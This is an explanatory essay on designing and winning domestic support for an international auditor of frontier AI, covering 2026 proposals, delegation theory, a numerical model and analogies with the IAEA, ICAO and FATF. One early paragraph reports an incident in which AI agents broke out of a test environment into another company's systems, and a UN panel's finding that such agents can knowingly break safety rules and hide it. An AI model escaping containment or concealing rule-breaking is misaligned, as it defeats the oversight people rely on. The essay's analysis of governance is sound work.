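# Designing international bodies to audit frontier AI, and winning domestic support for them

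## What an international AI auditor would do and why domestic support matters

An international AI auditor is a proposed institution that would examine the most capable AI systems, the companies that build them or the national authorities that supervise those companies, and report whether they meet an agreed standard. As of December 2026, no such institution with binding powers exists. Heads of government, company executives and scientists have called for one, mostly in general terms. The details matter because an auditor that reads reports from governments would need very different powers and levels of political backing from one whose staff run tests on a company's own computers.

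### Frontier AI, evaluations and audits

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which only a few developers build. US and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to findings of a United Nations scientific panel reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. Of the notable models the panel counted for 2025, 59 came from US institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The home state, meaning the country whose law governs the developer, is therefore the US or China for nearly every system that an international auditor would want to see.

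An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask a model to find exploitable flaws in software and compare its success rate with that of human specialists. They might also put it in a situation where it could break a rule unobserved and record how often it does. An audit is a broader examination of an AI system, its developer or its national supervisor against a stated standard, carried out by someone other than the party examined. Its evidence includes evaluation results and could also include security records, incident logs and interviews with staff.

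An incident from the summer of 2026 shows why an auditor's mandate should cover more than model testing. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws two lessons from the incident. The immediate one is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that today's training can produce agents with aims of their own, which knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. A good model evaluation might catch such behavior, but an auditor limited to model testing would have missed the security failures, because capability scores don't measure the people and procedures around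 a model.

Governments today mostly evaluate frontier AI models rather than audit them. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its US counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, examining its biological, cyber and software-development capabilities and the strength of its safeguards. Such agreements are voluntary. The developer has a large say in which model the testers see, for how long and with how much inside information, and it decides what to do about the results. The main reason to call this work evaluation rather than audit is that there is usually no agreed standard for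 the model to pass or fail.

Cooperation between the institutes is also voluntary. Several belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which they try to make their methods comparable. On 12 November 2026, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer work between their national AI bodies, including an exchange of testing practice. But the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, so officials cannot use it to gain access to a laboratory.

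### The proposals on the table in December 2026

During the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the most prominent proposal for something stronger. Their joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is less than a page long. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to look into a new international body that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

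Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 states and the European Commission, signed at the launch. The states included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that 32 states and the Commission had signed by 20 November. Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list. The first signatories were mostly countries that use frontier AI and bear its risks, and did not include the countries whose companies the institution would chiefly audit.

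The leaders left nearly every design question open. Hindustan Times noted that their call establishes no agency, creates no mandatory global testing regime and names no technical thresholds. The leaders also didn't specify who would pay, who would choose the inspectors, or whether "verification" means inspecting companies or checking up on governments. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which some new obligation begins. One candidate would be the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. To run such a system, somebody has to set the level, measure models against it, and be believed when they announce that a company has crossed it. The leaders specified only the meeting of states that would follow.

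Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, Anews reported. Stubb also prefers that model, inside the UN, but did not insist on it because he did not want people to reject the idea merely for being under the UN umbrella, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The outlet took this as a reference to the White House. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take the subject up, because the UN is a large organisation and those two groups work in a somewhat more focused way. Stubb, at least, seems to have been adapting the institution's form to the politics of the United States, which had not signed, before anyone had settled what the institution would do.

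Company chiefs have proposed their own schemes, and scientists followed with a letter in October 2026. The US government opposes global governance of AI and has agreed with China only on a hotline for high-risk incidents, as The Irish Times reported. China did not sign the September call either, but it accepts a UN role in overseeing AI.

On 9 November, at a meeting in Paris, nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed a second initiative, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories included Britain, France, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format, but they did not propose a new institution. Instead, "competent national authorities" are to establish or recognise the safety standards. Developers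 promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which would let a reluctant company do little. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

The signature counts do little to support the idea that governments find a network of national evaluators easier to accept than a new international body. Two weeks after the Paris meeting, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government behind the declaration, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The September call already had 32 states by then, but it had been open for seven weeks longer, and neither text commits its signatories to much. The Paris text did attract developers, though they were being asked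 for less.

The third track runs through the UN itself. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose findings appear above. It has 40 members and is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist and member states made the appointments (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, its members weigh existing evidence and report on it, but they do not test models or inspect anyone. In their preliminary report of July 2026, they described the institutions needed for independent assessment of capabilities and risks as "embryonic". A fuller report is due in 2027.

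The panel's reports feed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states. It first met in July 2026, and the next meeting is due in New York in 2027. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked states to agree on a risk management framework within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety arrangements and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no firm funding behind the summit's closing appeal and no evidence of a commitment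 from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year timetable.

Many of the governments in Bridgetown wanted AI capacity of their own as well as safety. Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of computing power. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A state with so little capacity cannot examine foreign models by itself, so it has a reason to want a shared auditor. But its government may find computing power and jobs much easier to defend to voters than a contribution to an inspectorate abroad.

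### Why an agreement between governments rests on politics at home

If governments agreed on an auditor, the agreement would still have to win and keep domestic support in each country, beginning with ratification. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999, and it has still not entered into force. Until it does, the treaty's organisation can run its worldwide network of monitoring stations but cannot carry out the on-site inspections that the treaty provides for. Governments can avoid ratification by choosing a non-binding text, as they did in Paris, but the next government can then drop the commitment without anyone's approval.

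Legislatures also control funding. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, admitted Palestine as a member in 2011, US laws from the 1990s required the government to stop its payments, which made up about 22 per cent of UNESCO's budget. An AI auditor could likewise lose funding because of laws written without its work in mind. It would also be expensive to run, since it would need a great deal of computing power for its tests and would have to hire people whom AI companies pay very well.

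Access may be even harder to secure. Iran signed an agreement in 2003 that gave IAEA inspectors wider rights, and applied it without ratifying it until 2006. It resumed applying the agreement under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped again in 2021 after its parliament passed a law requiring the government to do so. These changes had little to do with the inspectors' technical competence. The comparison with AI is imperfect, and the differences mostly make the auditor's position worse. Nuclear inspectors deal largely with state-controlled facilities, whereas an AI auditor would be asking private companies for access to their most valuable trade secrets, and those companies can lobby legislators and go to court.

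An international body could announce that a developer had failed a standard, but a national regulator or court would normally have to impose any fine, recall or ban. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to the whole idea. He argues that a global agreement takes years to negotiate and companies carry on in the meantime, although the European Union and the US government could already enforce existing European rules and laws against computer intrusion. This is a persuasive argument against waiting, but a weaker one against an auditor, because the auditor would depend on those same national authorities, and a government that will not enforce its own laws is unlikely to enforce an international finding.

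Countries without frontier developers have some leverage through their markets. Macron argued in a message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before getting access to markets. Mottley wanted the power to switch off a system as a condition of buying it. The European Union could probably get companies to accept a demand like that, but Barbados could not on its own.

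A state can still leave an international audit body after it has ratified the treaty, paid its contributions and opened its laboratories. The US government gave notice of withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2020, cancelled it in 2021 after a change of president, gave notice again in 2025 after another change, and left in January 2026. American elections explain these reversals much better than any change in the WHO's performance.

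Domestic politics may matter less for international bodies that attract little public attention, and many have worked that way for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits how well states supervise the safety of their airlines, and hardly any passengers could name it. An AI auditor might also go unnoticed in some countries, but this is unlikely in the United States, the home state that matters most, where the president has already opposed global control of AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

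### Legitimacy, and whose support counts

In discussions of support for international bodies, the word "legitimacy" often comes up, and it has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among citizens or elites that a body exercises its authority appropriately, whether or not they like a given decision. Researchers can measure it with surveys. In the philosophical sense, a body is legitimate if it actually has the right to make rules and to press others to comply with them.

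The standard philosophical treatment of legitimacy is Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They argue that the consent of states is not enough, partly because many governments do not represent their citizens and partly because weak states often have little real choice. They also reject the requirement that a global institution be a worldwide democracy, since nobody can build one at present. Their own standard requires the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also not commit serious injustices, must do more good than the feasible alternatives, and must not persistently depart from its own procedures and stated goals. Buchanan and Keohane treat these last three conditions as matters of degree, so an institution that meets them better has a stronger claim to legitimacy. Finally, the institution must release enough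 reliable information for outsiders to check whether it meets these conditions and to contest its goals.

An AI auditor could be perceived as legitimate without meeting the philosophical standard for legitimacy, or the reverse. If companies quietly steered an auditor toward lenient findings, the public might still trust it highly for years, until something went wrong. A scrupulous auditor might be widely disliked in a country whose leading politicians describe it as foreign interference. Perceived legitimacy matters most for winning domestic support, because questions about ratification, budgets and withdrawal depend on it. The philosophical standard is still a useful check, since people could support a design because they were misled about it.

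Mass support also differs from elite support. Elites here are politicians, senior officials, company executives, journalists and the leaders of civic groups. They negotiate the agreement, approve its funding and grant or refuse access. Most citizens will have no view of a new technical body until one of these elites offers an opinion. Political scientists call such an opinion an elite cue, a public statement from which citizens take their view of a body. The day after the September call, for example, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told the public on Facebook that AI's risks cross borders and that safeguards therefore need international cooperation (*Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, The Straits Times). Americans have heard the opposite from their president. Citizens influence elites mainly through elections, and through what politicians expect to happen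 at the next one.

General unease about AI does not necessarily mean support of either kind. Roughly two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres, according to a New York Times/Siena poll cited in The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. But a voter who objects to a data centre because of electricity bills can object just as strongly to foreign inspectors inside an American company.

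## Deciding how much authority to hand over

Americans who object to foreign inspectors object partly to the powers those inspectors would have. A government can remain free to ignore an international body's advice, or it can promise by treaty to admit the body's inspectors and act on what they find. Political scientists study the choices in between as problems of delegation. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent, who then acts for the principal. Here the principals would be states and the agent would be the auditor. On this definition, the states must be able to take the authority back.

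Many international agreements delegate no authority. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) distinguishes commitments, in which a state promises to behave in some way, from delegations, which give a body authority to make decisions or take actions. The Paris declaration of November 2026 consists of commitments. Under the paper's definition, the UN's scientific panel holds delegated authority even though nobody has to follow its advice, because a delegation need not be binding.

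Bradley and Kelley list eight types of authority. The UN panel has authority to research and advise. Monitoring and enforcement authority ranges from collecting governments' own reports to inspecting sites and imposing sanctions. Regulatory authority would let a body fill in the details of a treaty, for example by setting a capability threshold, and legislative authority would let it amend the treaty itself. A body with adjudicative authority could rule on a dispute over a failed test. Agenda-setting authority lets a body oblige states to take up a subject, and policy implementation means running programs, such as the regional computing pools that participants proposed in Bridgetown. Redelegation would let the auditor pass work to someone else, perhaps a national institute with better equipment.

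The leaders' call of September 2026 combines three of these types of authority. Setting standards is regulatory authority, verifying compliance is monitoring authority, and convening states when a model crosses a threshold is a form of agenda-setting authority. A legislature could accept one and refuse the others, so it helps to negotiate them separately.

### Why states delegate

The simplest reason for states to hand over authority is expertise. Staff who do the same job repeatedly for many countries learn things that no single government would. Bradley and Kelley cite the WHO, whose collected knowledge of outbreaks helps it plan against new viruses. The argument applies well to AI for most states, but less well for the United States and Britain, which have their own testing institutes.

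Delegation can also make a promise believable. Suppose the US and Chinese governments each agreed to keep their developers' AI systems below some level of dangerous capability. Each would have a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. An auditor with access to both countries' laboratories could reduce the temptation and the suspicion if both governments believed its reports.

The third benefit is that states can settle disputes and fill gaps without reopening the treaty. Negotiators in 2027 could not write down every test that will matter in 2030, but they could agree on who updates the tests and who decides when a home state says a test was unfair.

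States give up very different amounts in return for these benefits. Bradley and Kelley point out that the Dominican Republic takes on the same formal restrictions as Iran when it accepts nuclear inspections, but gives up nothing it was likely to do. Alter (2008) similarly distinguishes between delegation to courts that binds the state itself, which inherently compromises sovereignty, and delegation that binds others, which usually compromises it less. From the point of view of Finland or Kenya, a frontier AI auditor would mostly bind others, but it would bind the United States and China themselves. This difference probably explains much of who signed in September.

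### Agency loss and the tools of control

Hawkins and colleagues use "slack" to mean independent action by an agent that its principals do not want, and they divide it into two forms. Shirking means making too little effort, as when an auditor's staff rerun a developer's own tests and call the result an audit. Slippage means moving policy toward the agent's own preferences. For example, staff who privately favored a halt to AI development might set stricter thresholds than the states had agreed. Agency loss includes both the harm from slack and the money and effort states spend preventing it, so it is never zero.

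States have several ways to limit the loss, and each has some effect on politics at home.

A narrow mandate gives the auditor less room to drift from its purpose, and legislators can see what they are approving. But a mandate that names particular tests or capabilities would soon be out of date. States can instead set a goal and let the staff choose the methods, an approach Hawkins and colleagues call discretion. They distinguish it from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains once states have put their controls in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results.

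Budgets give states a cruder form of control. In the 1990s the United States withheld its UN dues until the organisation reformed. States can also give up this control by funding a body in advance, as the US and Iranian governments did for the tribunal that settled claims between them. Advance funding would protect an AI auditor from an annual fight in Congress, but legislators tend to dislike losing that leverage.

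Appointments and reporting rules are less visible ways for member states to keep some control. States can approve senior staff, lend the body their own officials, or require a board's consent before an inspection. Ministers can cite the consent requirement when critics at home ask who is in charge, but a state can also use it to delay an inspection it fears.

As a last resort, a country can withdraw. In 2005 the United States left the protocol that let the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, hear disputes over consular rights. Bradley and Kelley note that a stand-alone agreement is easier to leave than one that is part of a larger membership. A stand-alone AI auditor would therefore be easier to join and to abandon. An exit clause probably helps with ratification but makes a country's promise less believable.

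Bradford, Gadinis and Linos (2018), in *Unintended Agency Problems*, argue that the rules states adopt to protect themselves from one another later weaken their joint control over the body. If every important decision needs consensus, no state can be outvoted, but the states cannot easily rein in a secretariat that acts against their wishes. Reserving posts for each country's nationals produces a mixed staff who may come to identify with the organisation. When every state adds its priority to the mandate, the staff can choose which priorities to pursue. An AI body that tested systems for safety and also provided computing power to poorer countries, as some in Bridgetown might like, would run this last risk, but it might also be the only version that enough governments would join.

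### A numerical example

In formal models of delegation, a state weighs the information it gains from an agent against the loss from the agent's bias. Suppose a government must choose how strict a rule for frontier models should be. The right choice depends on how dangerous the models are, and the danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. The loss from a mistake is the square of the distance between the chosen rule and the right one, so an error of 2 gives a loss of 4 and an error of 4 gives a loss of 16.

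A government without information does best by choosing the midpoint, 6. Its expected loss is then the variance of the unknown danger, which is 12² ÷ 12 = 12 when the danger is spread evenly from 0 to 12.

Now suppose an auditor can find out the true danger but always prefers a rule stricter than the government's ideal by an amount b. If the government lets the auditor choose, the loss is b². Delegation is worthwhile when b² is less than 12, or b is below about 3.46. The government can accept quite a biased auditor because its own guess would be so poor.

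An auditor shared by two states has to suit both. If the states face the same unknown danger but differ by 6 points in how strict they would be, an auditor halfway between them has a bias of 3 from each state's point of view. Each then loses 9, which is better than the 12 it would lose alone. If the states are 8 points apart, each loses 16 and both refuse. Moving the auditor closer to one state doesn't help, because it moves away from the other. Even at 6 points apart, the auditor's position has to fall within a band less than 1 point wide, so one contested appointment could make the agreement fail.

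Better national testing narrows the range further. If a state's own institute cuts its variance from 12 to 3, the state will tolerate a bias of only √3, or about 1.73. If only one of the two states has such an institute, together they can bridge a gap of 1.73 + 3.46 = 5.2 points, so the agreement that worked at 6 points fails. By this logic, the countries that could contribute most to a shared auditor are also the ones that need it least.

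Oversight can make some agreements worthwhile that a state would otherwise reject. An auditor with a bias of 4 would cause the state a loss of 16, which is too much. If supervision brings the bias down to 2, the loss from bias falls to 4. The supervision itself adds the equivalent of 5, so the total loss is 9 and delegation is worthwhile again.

The model is heavily simplified. It treats rules that are too strict and too lax as equally harmful, which is hard to believe if a lax rule might allow a catastrophe. It assumes that states know the auditor's bias in advance. It also assumes that a state which doesn't delegate can set its own rule. Kenya cannot set rules inside a Californian laboratory, so it should accept more bias than the model implies.

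The model also leaves out voters. If many of them dislike foreign authority as such, their government suffers a political loss whatever the auditor does. If that loss is 4, a government that would otherwise accept a bias of up to 3.46 will accept only up to √8, or about 2.83. This helps explain why domestic support affects the terms of an agreement well before anyone votes on it.

### Agents or trustees

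The model also counts every disagreement between a state and its auditor as a loss. Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, argues that states sometimes want an agent who disagrees with them. For example, an inspector who takes instructions from the US government cannot reassure the Chinese government. States that need to convince somebody else choose what Alter calls a trustee. They select a trustee for its personal or professional reputation and let it decide by its own judgment or professional criteria, and it acts for a beneficiary other than the states.

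Alter's main examples are international courts. States find it hard to carry out threats to cut a trustee's budget, rewrite its mandate or replace its members. Even when they try, the threats may fail, because judges care about their standing as judges and may accept punishment rather than issue a ruling that would damage it. Governments then have to argue with the trustee in public or keep issues away from it. Alter also complains that principal-agent theory is nearly impossible to disprove. Its supporters have described the European Court of Justice both as a controlled agent, because its judges need reappointment, and as a fairly independent one, because changing European rules requires unanimity.

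On the other side, Elsig and Pollack (2012), in *Agents, trustees, and international courts*, tested principal-agent hypotheses on appointments to the appeals court of the World Trade Organization (WTO), where states have used the selection of judges to pursue their own interests. Later events strengthened their case. The US government blocked a judge's reappointment in 2016 over rulings it disliked and then refused all new appointments. By December 2019 the court had too few members to hear an appeal. Alter could fairly reply that the US went this far because milder pressure had not produced the rulings it wanted, but a trustee is not very secure if a state can shut it down, even if no state can sway its decisions.

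An AI auditor would need to be a trustee in at least one respect, because other countries cannot rely on its findings if the home state can edit them. That independence also makes it easy for politicians to object that unelected foreign experts are judging an American company. A reasonable compromise is to let member states set the auditor's scope and budget, and to give its professional staff the final say over its findings. Ministers could then defend the limits of the mandate at home without having to vouch for every result.

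### Competence against control

Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl describe a deeper problem, the governor's dilemma. Anyone who governs through agents wants them to be competent and obedient. But competence gives agents power of their own, and strict control stops them from developing or using their skills. On this view, states can't resolve the dilemma simply by choosing the best experts and supervising them enough.

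The numerical example can show the trade-off if the auditor no longer learns everything. Suppose an independent auditor has a bias of 3 and its tests leave a variance of only 1. A state that delegates to it loses 3² + 1 = 10. A tightly supervised auditor, staffed by officials on short loans from their governments, might have a bias of 1 but leave a variance of 10, for a loss of 1² + 10 = 11. The supervised auditor is the worse choice, even though the state agrees with it more. It would become the better choice if somewhat better staff brought its variance below 9.

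The scarcer good AI testers are, the more bargaining power an audit team has beyond what the treaty gives it. Companies pay testers so well that states would struggle to replace a team they had come to distrust.

Experts can also gain influence before a body exists. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) examines the origins of 180 randomly chosen organisations. States created only about 65 of them without help from the staff of existing bodies. In about 80 cases, staff seem only to have supported the negotiations, and in about 35 they had real input into the design. The figure of 35 is probably too low, because the researchers assumed a supporting role wherever the records were unclear. States alone designed 64 per cent of the organisations that needed little expertise, mostly forums where governments talk, but only 23 per cent of the highly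 technical ones.

The study's most striking case is UNAIDS, the UN program on HIV/AIDS. In 1993 wealthy donor states wanted a single new body to replace the AIDS programs of six agencies. When the agencies opposed the plan, the donors threatened to cut their funds. But the donors needed the agencies' knowledge and contacts, so they gave more discretion to people who disagreed with them and let the agencies' own staff design the new body. Those staff gave their agencies permanent places on its board, while states had to rotate through 22 seats.

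Donors had more success with the UN Environment Programme in the early 1980s. Its staff wanted a more ambitious plan for the Caribbean than the United States did. The US government cut its contributions, and the resulting agreement lacked the specific targets the staff had sought. The staff kept working on the new body despite having less influence, because they badly wanted it to exist.

In the AI case, by contrast, few people in the UN system have tested a frontier model. Most people with that experience work for the developers or a handful of national institutes, and they would probably draft much of any new auditor's design. If governments leave the technical annexes to them, they may make the important choices before a parliament sees the text.

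### What existing bodies can do

Comparisons with the IAEA are common in the debate over AI, but they often don't specify which of its powers are meant. *Measuring Delegation* (Brown, 2009) offers a more exact approach, adding up ten indicators of what an international body does for states, how freely it acts and what resources it has. For example, a body earns one point if its inspectors choose the time of a routine visit and another if they choose the place. It earns more if it can begin a special investigation without a state's request. Brown applied the measure to the IAEA and to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble.

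| Indicator in Brown's measure (range) | IAEA, 1958 | IAEA, 1998 | IMF, 1948 | IMF, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping rules and agreements (0–4) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Monitoring (0–7) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Judging compliance (0–3) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Enforcement (0–5) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Freedom to choose staff (0–3) | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Financial autonomy (0–6) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Management autonomy (0–2) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
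| How firmly states are bound (0–7) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Size of budget | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.02 | 4.8 |
| Size of staff | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Total | 16.9 | 28.7 | 11.4 | 27.5 |

The rows are more useful than the totals. Brown chose the weights, and a thousand extra employees count as much as the right to declare a state in breach of its obligations. The IAEA's slightly higher total therefore doesn't mean that it is more powerful than the IMF.

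The rows show that states expanded the IAEA's monitoring power far more than its enforcement power. Its monitoring score rose in 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty brought in wider inspections, and again in the 1990s, after inspectors had missed a secret nuclear program in Iraq. Its enforcement score stayed at 2 out of 5 for forty years. The agency can suspend a member's privileges and report a violation to the Security Council, whose member states decide how to respond.

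The IMF's staff instead gained influence through expertise and control over loans. By the 1980s, their negotiations with borrowers had become so complicated that the board almost never amended the resulting proposals. An AI auditor could not easily do the same because it has no loans to withhold, but it might gain similar influence if governments or large customers refused to buy models that it had not passed.

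Brown also tested whether the IAEA's authority follows the power of its strongest members. The agency's authority grew as the US share of world power declined, and the number of states with nuclear weapons or weapons programs explained little of the growth. This is weak evidence about causes, because it relies on two slow trends and fewer than fifty years of data, but it suggests that a body can gain authority without a sponsor whose power is rising.

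### Advisory, monitoring and stopping powers

An advisory body is the easiest to create. It usually needs no ratification, and politicians have little reason to attack a report that doesn't bind them. Its conclusions can embarrass a government but cannot force it to act. In 2006 the UN's Committee Against Torture called on the United States to close the Guantánamo Bay detention camp. The call was widely covered, but the camp stayed open. An advisory body on AI would also see only what developers publish or volunteer, and its staff would be tempted to exaggerate their warnings if they expected governments to discount them.

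Monitoring powers would let the auditor examine models and records that a developer would rather keep private, and report publicly whether they meet the standard. Governments are most reluctant to delegate authority over national security, and physical inspections add to that reluctance, as Bradley and Kelley observe. Auditing frontier AI involves both. But with monitoring, a government could promise its voters that the inspectors who visit a laboratory in California would also visit its competitors in China, which it couldn't promise with an advisory body that relies on volunteers.

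An auditor with stopping powers could order a developer to halt a training run or withdraw a model. The argument for these powers is that a dangerous model may spread faster than governments can confer, and that a home state may protect a company it considers a national asset. The legal obstacles are severe, especially in the United States. In 2006 a federal appeals court treated later decisions under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, as non-binding, partly to avoid a constitutional problem with delegating authority abroad. A threshold or stop order issued years after ratification could face the same objection. The UN Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China could each veto any action against their own companies.

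An order that the home state refused to carry out would show how little the auditor could do. It would also give politicians a powerful story about foreigners trying to shut down a national industry.

Monitoring therefore looks like the best place to begin, with the right to publish findings of non-compliance and to convene states within a fixed number of days. National authorities would keep the power to stop a developer. Legislatures could require them to respond to an adverse finding by a deadline, by acting or publicly explaining why they had not. This would be slower than a direct order, and perhaps too slow in an emergency. But the IAEA's monitoring powers grew after the failure in Iraq showed what was missing, and states could write a review into an AI treaty so that they reconsider its limits without waiting for a similar failure.

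## Choosing whether to inspect companies, governments or both

Governments that agree on monitoring powers must still decide whom the monitors will examine. International staff could test models at the developers' own sites, or they could check whether each government supervises its developers properly and leave inspection of the companies to national officials. Governments could also build on the testing institutes they already have, or rely on an industry-funded standards body.

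A hypothetical case helps to compare all four arrangements. An American company finishes a new version of a model that chemical firms in Germany and hospitals in Kenya already use. The new version can guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a dangerous virus, which exceeds a biological-risk threshold agreed by states. Someone has to discover this, tell the governments concerned and decide whether the company may release the model.

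### International inspectors at the developers' sites

Støre and Stubb mean this form when they cite the IAEA. Guterres and OpenAI's founders had already called for a similar agency, according to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*.

Under a standard agreement with the IAEA, a state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors check these accounts against what they count and measure on site, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to notice within about a month if eight kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, has gone missing. In states that accept a further agreement, like the one Iran signed in 2003, they can also visit undeclared places and swab surfaces for traces of material. If the accounts don't add up, the agency's staff report to a board of 35 governments, which decides whether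 to refer the case to the UN Security Council.

An AI inspectorate could copy much of this routine. Developers would declare their large computing clusters, training runs and most capable models. Inspectors would compare the declarations with chip purchases and electricity use, then run the agreed tests on the company's own machines. But nuclear accounting works because stolen plutonium is missing from the store. A thief can copy a model and leave the original, so inspectors could find every declared model in place and still miss the theft. They would have to rely more on computer logs and on the chips, which are physical objects.

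In the biological case, the inspectors would test the new version in California, with a good chance of finding the problem before release. The company and US officials would see the full results. Other governments would receive the finding without the questions and answers behind it, since those could serve as instructions for a weapon. Kenya would learn of the finding at the same time as Germany, which is the main attraction of this arrangement for states without their own testers. The inspectors could not stop the release, just as the IAEA cannot shut down a reactor. The US government could block it if Congress had given it the power. The European Commission could restrict the model in Germany under the EU's AI Act, while Kenya would have to act alone.

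Nearly all the loss of sovereignty would fall on the United States and China, and the nuclear precedent for inspecting them is less encouraging than Støre's comparison suggests. Both countries are among the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats differently from everyone else, and they accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI treaty on the same pattern would give inspectors limited rights in the two countries that matter most, and full rights in Finland and Kenya, where they would find little to inspect.

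*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) raises another objection to international inspection of companies. A state with leading laboratories will fear that foreign inspectors could take industrial secrets home, and that other states will try to use the inspectorate for this purpose. The paper favours having domestic regulators deal with the companies, partly because a regulator on the spot can respond faster.

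An inspectorate has no direct power over states that refuse to join. Nuclear exporters partly make up for this by agreeing not to sell reactors and fuel to most countries that don't accept full inspections. An AI inspectorate would need a similar agreement among the countries that make advanced chips.

### How aviation, shipping and banking bodies check governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how governments supervise their airlines. Its auditors work through a long questionnaire on eight elements, including whether the country has a proper aviation law, has enough qualified inspectors and follows up the faults those inspectors find. The auditors may visit an airline or airport, but they do so to check whether the national authority has done its job.

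ICAO publishes its audit results and flags the most serious failures, but it cannot ground an aircraft, so other governments decide what to do. After its auditors found such failures in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the US aviation authority downgraded the country's safety rating later that year. Thailand set up a new regulator, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

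Shipping has a useful rule for countries that stay outside a treaty. Port authorities inspect foreign ships against International Maritime Organization standards and can detain those that fall short. They give no better treatment to ships from countries that never signed the relevant treaty, so an owner can't avoid inspection by registering a ship in one of those countries.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, operates without a treaty. G7 leaders created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration (Trager 2026). To review a country, officials from other countries, such as bank supervisors, lawyers and financial investigators, first grade its laws against 40 recommendations. They then spend two weeks or more in the country, talking to supervisors, prosecutors and banks, and grade how well the system works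 in practice against 11 desired outcomes. FATF's members debate the draft report before it is published.

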